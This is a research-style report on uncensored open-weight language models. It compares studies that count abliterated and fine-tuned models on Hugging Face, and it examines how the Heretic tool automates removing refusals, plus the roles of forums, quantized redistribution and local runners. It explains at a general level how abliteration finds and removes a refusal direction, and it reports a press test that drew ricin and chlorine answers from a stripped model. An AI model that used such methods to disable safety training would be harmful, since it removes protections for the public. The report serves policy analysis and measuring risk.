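A keyword search finds only models whose uploaders used the expected words. Some uploaders give their models invented names and write almost nothing on the model card. Others may avoid words such as "uncensored" so that moderators don't notice their models. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that missing or misleading descriptions limit their method.

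UFinder fixes only part of this problem. It can identify an uncensored model whose card does not use the word, but only if the model is already among the candidates. Searches for terms about missing safeguards found 15,732 of the 17,104 candidates (92%). A model with an innocuous name and card would usually have stayed outside the graph, even if its ancestry suggested that it was uncensored.

All three studies also counted only models on Hugging Face. 10a Labs says the places it did not search include the Chinese sites ModelScope and Gitee, private repositories, self-hosted copies and direct downloads. Models that disappeared before the researchers collected their data are missing too. This affects growth figures as well as totals, because 10a Labs sorted the surviving repositories by publication date, and older models have had more time to disappear. The counts for the early months are therefore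 probably too low.

Lin and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound. That is probably right for models without safeguards, but less clear for models whose safeguards someone removed, because the total leaves out hidden models and includes base models that had no safeguards to remove. The three totals cannot be added together, because the same repository may appear in all of them and none of the studies reports the overlap.

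### Counts since March 2026

The NPR report carried by WXXI News in May 2026 puts the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. According to research it cites from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, abliterated models now outnumber those altered by other methods. In mid-2025 Lin and colleagues had found the opposite, with 548 models made by abliteration and 1,620 by training or fine-tuning. The order may well have reversed within a year as software that automates abliteration spread, but the two research groups may have classified models differently.

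The report does not explain how the 6,000 figure was calculated. If it comes from a search for "abliterated", it probably includes compressed copies, because redistributors usually keep the original model's name and add the file format at the end. In that case, it should be compared with 10a Labs' count of 12,360, not with its 3,471 originals.

In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic. The last tag refers to Heretic, a program that automates abliteration. The count is about half of 10a Labs' total from four months earlier, but 10a Labs used 55 search terms and collected whole accounts, whereas this count relies on three tags, so the difference doesn't show that models disappeared.

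According to The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times investigation, Heretic's creator Philipp Emanuel Weidmann says people have used the program to make more than 3,500 models, with over 13 million downloads in total. 10a Labs' monthly figures imply a little over 800 originals made with Heretic by early March 2026. Weidmann was speaking about two months later, so production would have had to rise very steeply to reach 3,500 originals. His count may include compressed copies. Nobody has independently checked either of his figures, and he has an interest in showing that the program is popular.

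### What each figure counts

| Figure | Source | What it counts | Date of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,608 repositories | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Text models that matched any of 18 search terms, including "roleplay" | September 2025 |
| 11,598 models | Lin and colleagues | Uploads that a graph classifier labelled as lacking safeguards, including base models and compressed copies | July 2025 |
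| 12,360 repositories | 10a Labs | Uploads that GPT-5 linked to the removal of safeguards, including copies and 178 datasets | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| 3,471 repositories | 10a Labs | The originals within that total, without copies, merges or datasets | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Over 6,000 models | WXXI News | Models listed as abliterated, probably including copies | May 2026 |
| Over 6,500 models | Stokel-Walker | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | July 2026 |
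| Over 3,500 models | The Insider | Models made with Heretic, according to its creator | May 2026 |
| 43.1 million downloads | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Public download counts for 7,771 of the 8,608 repositories | September 2025 |
| About 179 million downloads | Lin and colleagues | The average per model multiplied by 11,598; ten models account for 47% | July 2025 |
| Over 13 million downloads | The Insider | Downloads of models made with Heretic, according to its creator | May 2026 |

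## Tools that automate the removal of safeguards

Producers of the 3,471 originals in 10a Labs' count needed less knowledge over time. In early 2024 they had to prepare training data or work directly with a model's activations, but two years later a program could do nearly all of this. The best-known such program is Heretic, which the German mathematician Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released in November 2025. The monthly output of new uncensored models nearly quadrupled over the following months, though Heretic probably accounts for only part of the increase.

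### Filtered data and general frameworks

In 2023 producers mostly made uncensored models by fine-tuning on conversations without refusals. Lin and colleagues name WizardLM-7B-Uncensored as a prominent example. Someone first had to search a large collection of sample conversations and delete the answers in which the assistant declined or lectured the user. This required judgement, because leaving in too many refusals would teach the new model to refuse, and deleting too much would leave it with fewer good answers to learn from.

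When someone publishes a filtered dataset, later producers of uncensored models don't have to do the filtering themselves. By July 2025, Lin and colleagues' classifier had identified 161 datasets on Hugging Face with refusals and similar material removed, and another 398 containing harmful content. The classifier was less reliable for datasets (92.5% precision) than for models, so these totals are approximate.

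The producer still had to train the model. General fine-tuning frameworks, which are software packages that load a model, format the examples, run the training and save the result, handled much of the programming. Low-rank adaptation reduced the computing power required. Neither was designed to remove safeguards, and the producer must still judge whether the examples are good and whether the model has trained for too long and started repeating them.

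10a Labs reports that between 69% and 75% of producers who used fine-tuning methods uploaded only one model, and that those who trained on refusal-filtered data averaged 2.1 models each. Some producers may have found the work too hard to repeat, while others may have already made the model they wanted.

### Shared abliteration scripts

Abliteration made the training unnecessary. In 2024 the AI specialist Maxime Labonne published an explanation of the method on Hugging Face with his code. According to t3n's *Abliteration*, a German report on the post, the code compared a model's internal responses to harmless and harmful requests, calculated possible refusal directions from the differences, and kept the one whose removal led the model to answer the most requests.

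With the code, producers no longer had to turn a research paper into a working program. But t3n called the procedure quite complex and recommended it only to readers who felt they had the technical skill. According to 10a Labs, producers at the time typically used TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models.

Abliteration did not immediately become the usual method once a script was available. In mid-2025, a year after Labonne's post, Lin and colleagues found about three fine-tuned uncensored models for every abliterated one. Fine-tuning's head start of more than a year explains some of the gap, and the scripts were still hard to use, which may also have contributed.

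### What Heretic automated

Deciding how much to change the model is the hardest part of abliteration to explain in a tutorial, because a weak edit leaves refusals in place and a heavy one damages the model. One edited version might refuse 3 of 100 harmful requests and otherwise write much as before, while another refuses none but makes more mistakes. The person editing the model has to find such versions by trial and error and then choose between them.

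Heretic automates the trial and error. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ araçlarındaki sansürü kaldıran Heretic'in geliştiricisi evinde ölü bulundu*, a Turkish report, explains that the program tries different settings and looks for those that reduce refusals while preserving as much of the model's original ability as possible. Users therefore don't need to know the model's architecture in detail. Weidmann turned some of an expert's tacit knowledge into a search a computer can run.

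10a Labs describes the process as a single typed command, and WXXI News describes it as two lines of instructions. The program's own page, quoted in Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes*, claims that it works "completely automatically". That is a fair description of the editing, but a user still has to install the software, choose a model that the program supports, and have a computer that can load it. Someone who has never used a command line would have to learn how. A model can also score well on the program's automatic measures and still be worse at a task that they do not cover.

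### The Financial Times test

In May 2026, the Financial Times used Heretic, taken from the code-sharing site GitHub, to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. According to The Irish Times, the altered model then responded to questions the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of ricin. The reporters and the security company Alice also tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 with its safeguards removed. It responded to a question about dispersing chlorine gas indoors and wrote code to steal credit card details. Google replied that abliteration was "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

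The test is useful because people other than the developer ran the program and it did what he claimed. It is weaker evidence of how easy the whole job is. The reporters had Alice's help, and they do not say whether the ten minutes include installing the program and downloading the model, what computer they used, or how large the model was. Llama 3.3 is best known as a 70-billion-parameter model, which would need about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. That is far more than an ordinary laptop has, so they may have used a smaller or compressed version. They also give no measure of how accurate the answers were.

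The figures in the Financial Times, 3,500 models and 13 million downloads, came from Weidmann himself. He later put the downloads at more than 100 million on Hugging Face alone, according to HeadTopics' *Heretic-Entwickler Philipp Emanuel Weidmann ist tot*, a summary of an article by the German technology publisher heise. That is more than twice the total Sokhansanj recorded for uncensored models of every kind in September 2025. Downloads could have risen that much, but nobody has independently checked the increase, and the later figure may include repackaged copies that the earlier one left out.

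### Output before and after Heretic

10a Labs provides the best independent evidence of Heretic's effect. It found no originals made with Heretic in October 2025 but 132 in November, which was 55.5% of that month's output. The share was 54% in the first months of 2026.

| | January 2024 to October 2025 | November 2025 to early March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New originals per month | about 89 | about 338 |
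| Of these, labelled as made with Heretic | none | about 185 |
| Of these, with no Heretic label | about 89 | about 150 |
| Known producers by the end of the period | roughly 640 | over 1,055 |

The split between models with and without a Heretic label in the later period is an estimate. It assumes a Heretic share of about 55% throughout, because 10a Labs gives no separate figure for December.

Total output rose 3.8 times, and the timing suggests that Heretic was a major cause. Producers adopted it within weeks. Many of the Heretic models seem to have added to the output of older methods rather than replaced it, since about 106 of November's originals had no Heretic label, slightly more than the earlier monthly average.

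However, output without a Heretic label also grew, from about 89 a month to about 150, so something else may have been raising production too. One possibility is the supply of new models to remove safeguards from. Each new release from Google or Alibaba needs its own uncensored version, so producers have more to do when developers publish more models. 10a Labs attributes the continuing flow partly to a wider choice of source models. One Heretic user, MuXodious, covered 72 families of base models in 79 days, which required both a fast tool and many models to use it on.

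No single new group of models obviously drove the jump. Models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, before Heretic existed, and their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. A general increase in releases from both Chinese and Western developers could still explain the jump, since it would not show up in these shares.

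The average of 89 may also be too low a baseline, because it covers 22 months in which production was probably growing. Lin and colleagues found that monthly uploads of uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Their count is wider than 10a Labs' count of originals, so the two are not directly comparable, but it shows that uploads were rising steeply well before Heretic was available.

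A more cautious estimate assumes that, without Heretic, producers would have made only the 150 models a month that don't carry its label. Heretic would then have multiplied monthly output by about 2.3, from 150 to 338. This figure is easier to defend than 3.8, but it is still too high if some Heretic users would otherwise have used an older method.

It could also be too low, because the labels come from what producers write about their models. 21% of originals show no sign of the technique used, and another 17% have descriptions that mention abliteration without naming a tool. If the same proportions held after November 2025, about 130 of the 338 monthly originals had no named tool, and most of the apparent growth in other methods could be unlabelled Heretic models. The rise in total output does not depend on these labels. Researchers could separate Heretic's effect from the supply of new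 models by comparing how many uncensored versions similar base models had before and after its release, but nobody has published such a comparison.

More original uncensored models do not necessarily mean more use. 10a Labs found that the number of applications built on uncensored models began growing faster in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared.

### New producers and busier ones

The output of uncensored models can rise because newcomers start removing safeguards or because experienced producers work faster, but only the first would show that the skill barrier had fallen. 10a Labs credits Heretic with expanding the number of known producers from roughly 640 to over 1,055. About 29 new accounts appeared each month before Heretic's release, and about 92 a month afterwards.

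10a Labs' other figures suggest that fewer than half of the new producers used Heretic. Heretic users made an average of 4.6 models each, so the roughly 830 original models labelled as made with Heretic came from about 180 accounts. Even if all those accounts were new, about 235 of the 415 additional producers used something else or did not name their tool. Some of these producers could have used Heretic without saying so, especially if casual users tend to write less about their models.

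Heretic users were more likely to publish more than one model. Only 48.7% had published just one, well below the share for fine-tuning, even though they had had at most four and a half months to publish a second. 10a Labs concludes that the tool expanded the pool of repeat producers. This pattern is consistent with Heretic being easy to reuse, but it would also be consistent with experienced producers who already published regularly adopting Heretic to save time. 10a Labs does not report how many Heretic users had removed safeguards before.

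Alice's research, cited by WXXI News, found that Heretic had become more popular on GitHub since February 2026. By then, the program had already accounted for more than half of the new originals in one month. This order suggests that regular producers adopted it first and a wider public followed, although interest on GitHub is only a rough sign of use. DonanımHaber reports that the project has more than 43,000 stars, which are bookmarks that users can add without ever running the program.

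These figures exclude people who remove a model's safeguards for their own use and never upload the result. Easier tools may add more people to this group than to any other, since someone who only wants a private copy has no reason to publish it. The number of published models is therefore a poor measure of how many beginners can now remove safeguards.

### Dual use and the limits of restriction

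Restricting general fine-tuning frameworks to raise the skill barrier again would mostly burden people who have no interest in removing safeguards. A hospital that trains a model on medical notes and a producer who trains one on conversations without refusals can run the same program in the same way, with only the examples differing. To tell them apart, the framework's developers would have to inspect private data on users' computers. If they built such a check into an open-source program, a user who could edit the code could delete it.

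Nobody has measured how often the frameworks are used to remove safeguards, but uncensored models are a small part of what people publish. The 11,598 models in Lin and colleagues' study amount to about 1.7% of the language models that Hugging Face hosted in June 2024. That percentage does not measure use of the frameworks directly, because many published models are only compressed copies and much training happens in private. Still, it suggests that the frameworks are used far more for ordinary work. Even a successful restriction on fine-tuning would not prevent abliteration.

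Researchers use TransformerLens to study how language models work, including how they represent refusal. Restricting it would also hinder the people trying to make safeguards harder to remove.

Heretic is an easier target because its main purpose is to remove refusals, but GitHub's rules do not clearly exclude it. The company told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but allows source code that could be used to develop malware because it has educational value for security researchers. Heretic's purpose has also become less clear-cut. Version 2.0, released in November 2026, added options to reduce repetitive and overly flattering answers, which many developers would regard as an improvement. A rule against software that edits out trained behaviour would also cover this use.

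A ban would now come after anyone has had a year to copy Heretic. Weidmann had told NPR that he was working to keep the program available if platforms such as Hugging Face removed abliterated models. On 28 November 2026, according to DonanımHaber, he ended development and archived the project without naming a successor, leaving its users to decide how to continue. Police found him dead at his home in Bhopal, India, the next day. Existing copies of Heretic still work on the models they already support, but a future model with a different internal design may require changes by someone who understands both the program and the model.

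## Forums, tutorials and video guides

Someone who wants to use a program like Heretic still has to hear of it, install it and work out what to do when it fails. Running a finished uncensored model involves similar but smaller problems. People learn to solve them from written guides, shared code, videos and one another. There is clear evidence that people who make uncensored models have copied a few people's code many times, but much less evidence that guides have taught beginners to make them.

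### What each medium passes on

A written guide lists steps in order. A good author also explains the reasons for them, so that the reader can adapt a step that doesn't fit. But the author has to guess what computer and software the reader has, and a beginner may get stuck if an update has changed a single command.

A notebook is a document that mixes explanations with blocks of code, which the reader can run one at a time. Some services run notebooks on their own machines, so the reader needs only a browser. The author has already written and tested the code, so the reader has to understand it only if a block fails.

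A video shows what a successful attempt looks like, including how long a normal pause lasts, which warnings the presenter ignores and how a working model answers. Written guides often omit such details because they seem too obvious to mention.

On a forum, a beginner can ask a question that the guide does not cover. Suppose a newly edited model answers every request but repeats its last sentence endlessly. The beginner may not know whether the edit, the compressed file or the chat program is at fault, and so cannot tell which guide to consult. An experienced user might recognise the problem from a two-line description. Forums come closer than tutorials or videos to passing on tacit knowledge, although the beginner may rely on the expert's judgement without learning to make it. The answer also stays online for others with the same problem.

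*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that offers a rough comparison. The experiment gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to work through a series of procedures without human help. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Only nine of the 153 participants (about 6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

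The participants could read forums but not post on them, so they could not ask questions there. This may have contributed to the failures, but the trial cannot show whether it did, because no group could post. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill, whereas code in a notebook can run the same way for everyone with a suitable machine. The 6% is therefore not an estimate of how many people could follow a guide to removing a model's safeguards. But the trial is a good reason not to treat a video's popularity as evidence that its viewers succeed, since people can find a source very helpful and still fail at the task.

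### Six scripts behind 180 models

The clearest signs of copying are in the descriptions that producers write for their models. By July 2025, Lin and colleagues had identified 548 abliterated models on Hugging Face. The descriptions of 180 named the script used to make them, and only six different scripts were named. Four were on GitHub, one on Google's notebook service Colab, and one on Hugging Face. Judging by the paper's reference list, just four people wrote the six scripts. That is an average of 30 models per script, though Lin and colleagues do not say how evenly the models were divided.

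The other 368 descriptions named no script. The people who made those models may have used the same six scripts, adapted them or written their own code. People who copy a script may also be more likely to mention it than people who write their own, so the six scripts may not account for all 548 models. It is safer to conclude that at least 180 of them, or about a third, came from scripts that anyone could copy.

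The number of people who benefited is harder to estimate. The 180 models could have come from 100 beginners or from a handful of enthusiasts, because one person can run a script on dozens of models, and the people who wrote the scripts may have made some of the 180 themselves.

Producers who fine-tuned models seem to have reused finished datasets more than code. Lin and colleagues found eight scripts for deleting refusals from sample conversations, which people had used to make only 12 datasets. But the makers of 53 other datasets had combined existing filtered ones, and producers used one filtered dataset to fine-tune 87 uncensored models.

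The eight scripts search for a total of 227 stock refusal phrases. Anyone who reuses such a list doesn't have to collect the phrases, but will miss refusals worded in unusual ways, which then stay in the data. Lin and colleagues used the same 227 phrases to test whether models refused harmful requests. Their test would have counted an unusually worded refusal as compliance, so the true compliance rates may be somewhat lower than those they report.

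### Instruction on underground forums

Lin and colleagues also searched three underground forums, Hack Forums, XSS and BreachForums, where sellers had promoted malicious AI applications. Their search for 1,124 terms taken from the names of uncensored models returned 16,106 listings. After they filtered these with 145 terms related to language models and checked the remainder by hand, 32 listings were left, or about one in 500.

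Twenty of the 32 (62.5%) promoted applications built on uncensored models. In the other 12, experienced users explained how newcomers could build a private application around an existing uncensored model instead of paying for a service such as WormGPT. Between them, they recommended 60 models. These instructions are evidence that people were learning to run uncensored models, but they provide little information about how anyone learned to remove safeguards.

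Twelve sets of instructions is very few, but the one-in-500 figure does not measure the share of forum activity that concerns uncensored models. The 16,106 listings were already a selection, and many probably matched only because a model shares its name with something else. A few guides can also have a large effect, since thousands of people can read the same one, though Lin and colleagues do not report how many did.

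The search would also have missed some relevant posts, such as a request for "an AI with no limits" that did not name a model. A tutorial on removing safeguards might mention only the original model and the method, so searching for the names of uncensored models is better at finding people who use them than people who make them. The search also did not cover private messages, closed groups or models released after the researchers compiled their list. The 32 listings are therefore a minimum for three forums, and too few to tell whether instruction was becoming more common.

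A much broader study found plenty of discussion but few signs of successful learning. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, collected 97,895 cybercrime forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025. Their search terms, such as "LLM" and "prompt", were general enough that they could find posts that never name an uncensored model. They read about 3,200 threads closely and later added a sample that runs to July 2026.

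Some threads concerned "Dark AI", a label for chatbots that sellers advertise as having no safeguards. Most people discussing them wanted free access, speculated about the future of hacking or complained that the code did not work without expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence of beginners describing success in using them to learn or to produce working tools. They also cite an earlier analysis of 160 forum threads, which found very little successful adoption of such products.

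The study's researchers had a language model sort the threads, and it labelled 106 of them as accounts of someone overcoming a barrier with AI. When the researchers read the threads themselves, they found that these detailed labels were almost always wrong, so they did not use them as measurements.

Forum members directed newcomers to jailbroken or retrained models but rarely discussed using them. Experienced members could also be unhelpful. When one user posted a method for using an AI model to disguise malware, another replied that such work would make a security analyst's job easy. Such ridicule may discourage beginners from asking questions that a guide leaves unanswered.

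Hughes and colleagues argue that newcomers value the companionship and shared identity of these forums as much as the knowledge. Some buy hacking guides to act the part of a hacker, much as others install a hackers' operating system they have little use for. If they are right, few people in a busy thread full of tutorials may intend to follow them.

The lack of success stories is some evidence that members haven't found a reliable method, because anyone who could demonstrate one would gain status and could sell it. But the most successful users may prefer to keep quiet, and the researchers acknowledge that some communities may have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube.

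More importantly, Hughes and colleagues looked for success at cybercrime, which takes more than a compliant model. A beginner might get an uncensored model running and still fail to write working malware with it. That person would look like a failure in this study, even though they had managed to obtain and run the model. Members also shared jailbreaks for open models that run offline, which suggests that at least some of them could already run one.

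### Reddit, Discord, 4chan and YouTube

Research on more open communities has focused more on jailbreak prompts than on altered weights. *Do Anything Now* (2023) gathered prompts from Reddit, six Discord servers and other sources. On one small Discord server, 17 of the 24 prompts collected were jailbreaks, compared with 24 of 654 in a Reddit community. People need an invitation link to join a Discord server, and the researchers used a directory to help find theirs. Servers not listed in such directories are harder to study, and people may share the most sensitive advice there.

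*PrompTrend* (2025) reports that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it tracked appeared first on Discord. In the researchers' tests, prompts from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from GitHub 1.3%. These rates are weak evidence about guides for altering weights, because the tests included models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which those companies can update to block a known prompt.

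Two studies of people who make sexual images of others without their consent show more about how users teach each other. Both concern image generators, so their findings apply to language models only by analogy. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that "Educators" were one of the two dominant groups in a 4chan community, while most of the people sharing resources on Reddit were promoting commercial tools. The 4chan community uses one thread at a time and starts a new one when the old one reaches the site's post limit, so someone has to repost or link to the guides each time. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), which also covers 4chan, concludes that shared techniques and fine-tuned models lower the technical and financial barriers to making such images.

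None of these studies measures whether people who read a guide succeed, and none examines YouTube tutorials. View counts are a poor measure of success because they include people who were only curious and people who tried and gave up. To test this properly, researchers would give beginners different kinds of guide, let some of them ask questions on a forum, and then check whether the models they produced still refused harmful requests or had been damaged.

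### When a finished model is available

Guides to removing safeguards matter less if beginners can download an already modified model or use a program that removes the safeguards for them. WXXI News, citing Alice's research, reports that a user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls. Another user recommended a program, Heretic, instead of explaining the method.

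Application builders also tend to choose models that are easy to install. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. The README, a file that introduces the project, mentions Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models, in 43% of them. Only 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. These builders may never need to learn how refusal works. But a README often contains installation instructions, so many of these projects still come with a short guide, and users usually still have something to learn.

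Guides are probably least useful to an end user who wants a popular model that somebody has already altered. They may matter more to a producer who wants to alter a new model that existing programs do not support. The end of Heretic's development makes that situation more likely. Producers may not keep turning to forums for help, however. Members of the cybercrime forums that Hughes and colleagues studied complained of falling traffic, and a beginner can now ask an AI assistant about an unexpected error.

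Guides can also lead people to copies of models that are otherwise hard to find. *From Celebrities to Anyone* collected links to image models from 4chan posts and the technique guides that members shared. It found that 98.7% of the models made for sexual content were shared through a single public archive, which stores models that other sites have removed. If Hugging Face deleted its uncensored language models, forum users could direct people to surviving copies in the same way, which would help beginners more than instructions for abliteration.

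## Repackaged copies, local programs and hosted services

People who remove a model's safeguards often upload the result as large files meant for other programmers. A beginner with an ordinary laptop could do little with them. Others reduce what an end user has to know. Redistributors compress the files, programmers write software that downloads and runs the compressed copies, and some companies run uncensored models on their own machines and sell access.

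### Quantization

A computer has to hold a model's weights in memory while the model runs. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits (two bytes), so 8 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. At four bits (half a byte), the same weights take up about 4 gigabytes. The general rule is:

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

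| Weights | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |

Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so quantizing weights from sixteen bits to four requires rounding them. One common scheme divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale factor for each block. If the factor is 0.1, a weight of 0.42 becomes the whole number 4, which the program reads back as 0.4. A weight of 0.07 becomes 1 and is read back as 0.1. These errors are large for single weights, but each step of the model's calculation combines thousands of weights, and many of the errors cancel.

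The scale factors also take up space. A 16-bit factor shared by 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so the model with 8 billion weights needs about 4.5 gigabytes. The program also needs memory for the conversation, and needs more as the conversation gets longer. A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory can still run the model, but it could not load the 16-bit version.

Producers tend to work on models of about this size. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the most common model size was 8.1 billion weights, with about 1,750 examples, and that the most common repository size was 15.8 gigabytes. Weights that take up 15.8 gigabytes would leave almost no room for a conversation on a 16-gigabyte graphics card, although the paper describes such models as a comfortable fit for cards with 16 to 24 gigabytes of memory. A four-bit copy fits easily on any of these cards, and some quantized models run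 on smartphones. A model with 70 billion weights needs 35 gigabytes even at four bits, which is more than any of these cards has.

Compressing a model seems to have little effect on how often it answers harmful requests. Lin and colleagues tested 12 compressed uncensored models, which answered 68.11% of harmful prompts, compared with 71.90% for the models they came from. With so few models, the difference could be due to chance. A redistributor who has never thought about safeguards can therefore pass on a model that lacks them. The test counted refusals and rated how harmful the answers were, so it does not show how much accuracy the models lost through compression.

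### What local programs automate

Someone who runs an uncompressed model in Python has to install several compatible software libraries, load the model's files, and arrange each message in the format used in the model's training. If the format is wrong, the model may ramble or generate the user's next question and answer it.

Most compressed copies use GGUF, a format that avoids these problems. It packs the weights and the necessary settings into one file, which the open-source program llama.cpp can run. Sokhansanj explains that llama.cpp can use a computer's ordinary memory as well as the memory on its graphics card, so a home computer can run a larger model, though more slowly. Of the 8,644 quantized models that Lin and colleagues identified, 5,595 (65%) used the compression methods that go with GGUF.

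The user still has to find the right file and choose between several degrees of compression. Programs with a registry, a catalogue of models already packaged for that program, can also do this for the user. In Ollama, the best known of them, the user gives a model's short name, and the program fetches a compressed copy, loads it and opens a chat. Other software on the same computer can then send requests to the model, so an application builder doesn't have to write code to run it. According to 10a Labs, users can add a model listed in Ollama's registry with a single command.

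The steps are the same for an uncensored model. A student who has used a local program to run an ordinary Llama model for homework already has the skill to run a version without safeguards, and needs only to know that one exists. Tutorials written for privacy-conscious office workers or hobbyists teach the same skill. This is a better reason to think that the barrier for end users is low than any count of uncensored models. We don't know how low it is, because nobody has published a trial of how many beginners can install such a program and get it working.

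### The people who make the copies

10a Labs's counts on Hugging Face work out to about 2.4 compressed copies for every original. One producer, huihui-ai, made 192 of the originals, and other people repackaged these about 1,800 times, an average of more than nine copies each. Without huihui-ai, the overall average falls to about 1.9. 10a Labs does not report how many originals have no compressed copy. If there are many, a large share of what producers upload never reaches people who depend on local programs.

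Producers and redistributors are mostly different people. 10a Labs counted at least 1,011 redistributors, while the 24% of producers who also redistribute number about 250. The other 800 or so producers may not know how to package a model for home computers, or they may expect someone else to do it. Either way, a producer doesn't need to know how to package a model for beginners to end up using it. Redistributors take models from public pages, and 10a Labs saw no sign that they arrange this with the producers.

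Redistribution is far more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, while the 22 busiest producers made only 31% of the originals.

| Account | Copies of uncensored models | Share of all copies | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% | Partly automated, takes public requests |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% | Picked models described as uncensored |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% | A student's large conversion project |
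| mlx-community | 218 | 3% | About 4,000 members, converts models for Apple computers |
| tensorblock | 127 | 2% | Three people, automated conversion |

The three accounts may represent fewer than three independent groups. RichardErkhov's profile identifies its owner as part of "Team mradermacher", and the two accounts together made 40% of the copies. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* treated mradermacher as a single contributor, but 10a Labs reports that the account calls itself a team.

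Downloads are also concentrated among a small number of accounts. In September 2025, according to *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, five accounts supplied 60.6% of all recorded downloads of uncensored models, and 20 accounts supplied 85.8%. These figures include accounts that produce the models as well as those that redistribute them.

More than a few people have the skill to convert models, even though conversion is concentrated in a few accounts. 10a Labs attributes the concentration to automated conversion, request systems and teamwork, which let those accounts handle thousands of models. None of these is a rare technical ability. Lin and colleagues list a conversion service on Hugging Face among the tools that people used, so someone who wants to compress a model may not need to install anything. The busiest accounts also seem to be replaceable. TheBloke made many of the most popular compressed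 models in earlier years, including uncensored ones, but Sokhansanj reports that the account had become less active by 2025, when mradermacher was hosting more uncensored models than any other account.

### Conversion on request

Some redistributors compress models on request. Mradermacher has a public page where anyone can request a model, with roughly 3,000 discussions on it. A person who knows that compressed versions exist, but not how to make one, can post the name of an uncensored model that is too large for their laptop and come back later for a smaller version.

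10a Labs concludes that these redistributors respond more to what users want than to what producers release. This could explain why huihui-ai's models have so many copies while others have few. The evidence for this conclusion is thin because 10a Labs does not report how many of the 3,000 discussions concern uncensored models, how many requests mradermacher granted, or how long people waited.

Conversion software rounds a model's numbers and rewrites its files in the same way whether or not the model refuses harmful requests. Someone who automates the process for every popular new model will therefore convert uncensored ones along with the rest. RichardErkhov, the student with more than 26,000 models, fits this description. The same is very probably true of tensorblock and of mlx-community, which exists to make models run on Apple computers.

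The two largest accounts seem less indifferent to what they redistribute. Triangle104 chose models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with missing safeguards. 10a Labs also estimates that uncensored models make up 80% of mradermacher's total output and 74% of Triangle104's. If these estimates are right, a large part of redistribution is deliberate.

The percentages look unreliable, though. For RichardErkhov, 10a Labs gives a share of 6%, but 364 models out of 26,000 is only 1.4%. For mlx-community it gives 45%, which would mean that a community of 4,000 people had converted fewer than 500 models. The calculation seems to have left out much of what these accounts published, perhaps because it covered only repositories found in the search for uncensored models. The same omission would make mradermacher look more selective than it is. Triangle104 made 11% of the copies, and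 its choice of models is better evidence of intent than any of these shares.

### Copies on other platforms

Models also spread from Hugging Face to other hosting sites. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for each model's name and author and found matches for 3,826 models, or 33%.

| Platform | Models found |
|---|---|
| OpenCSG | 2,473 |
| ModelScope | 1,670 |
| Kaggle | 83 |
| John Snow Labs | 78 |
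| WiseModel | 1 |

The rows add up to more than 3,826 because some models appear on several platforms. OpenCSG and ModelScope account for nearly all of the spread. Sokhansanj had considered ModelScope an unlikely outlet, partly because the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models there, but 1,670 of them had appeared on it by mid-2025.

Many of these copies probably exist because smaller platforms import models from Hugging Face to make their own collections more attractive. In that case, nobody had to single out the uncensored models for copying. Lin and colleagues did not look up a sample of ordinary models in the same way, so their study can't show whether uncensored models spread more than others. The 33% is the share of uncensored models that have a copy elsewhere, and it doesn't measure any special effort to preserve them.

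The true share is probably higher. A search by name and author misses renamed copies, and Lin and colleagues did not check Ollama's registry, which 10a Labs considers the main place outside Hugging Face where copies remain available. A listing there is more useful to a beginner than several on OpenCSG, because a local program can download the model automatically. Copies on the other platforms mostly help people who already know what they are looking for.

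### Why applications multiplied

Many people use uncensored models through applications built by others. 10a Labs found 1,643 of these applications on GitHub. About 30 appeared each month in mid-2024, rising to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, before Heretic existed.

Heretic therefore cannot have started the growth. 10a Labs suggests that Ollama did, because Ollama's registry was maturing at about the same time, and concludes that application builders respond more to how easy a model is to run than to how many models are available. If so, a new way of packaging models matters more to the public than a new tool for removing safeguards, which matters less than it appears to.

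A comparison of two producers gives this explanation some support. The Dolphin family of uncensored models, which Ollama's registry lists by default, is used in 499 of the 1,643 applications (30%). Huihui-ai's models have 1,800 compressed copies but are used in only 109. If the number of copies on Hugging Face determined which models people built with, huihui-ai's should appear in many more applications.

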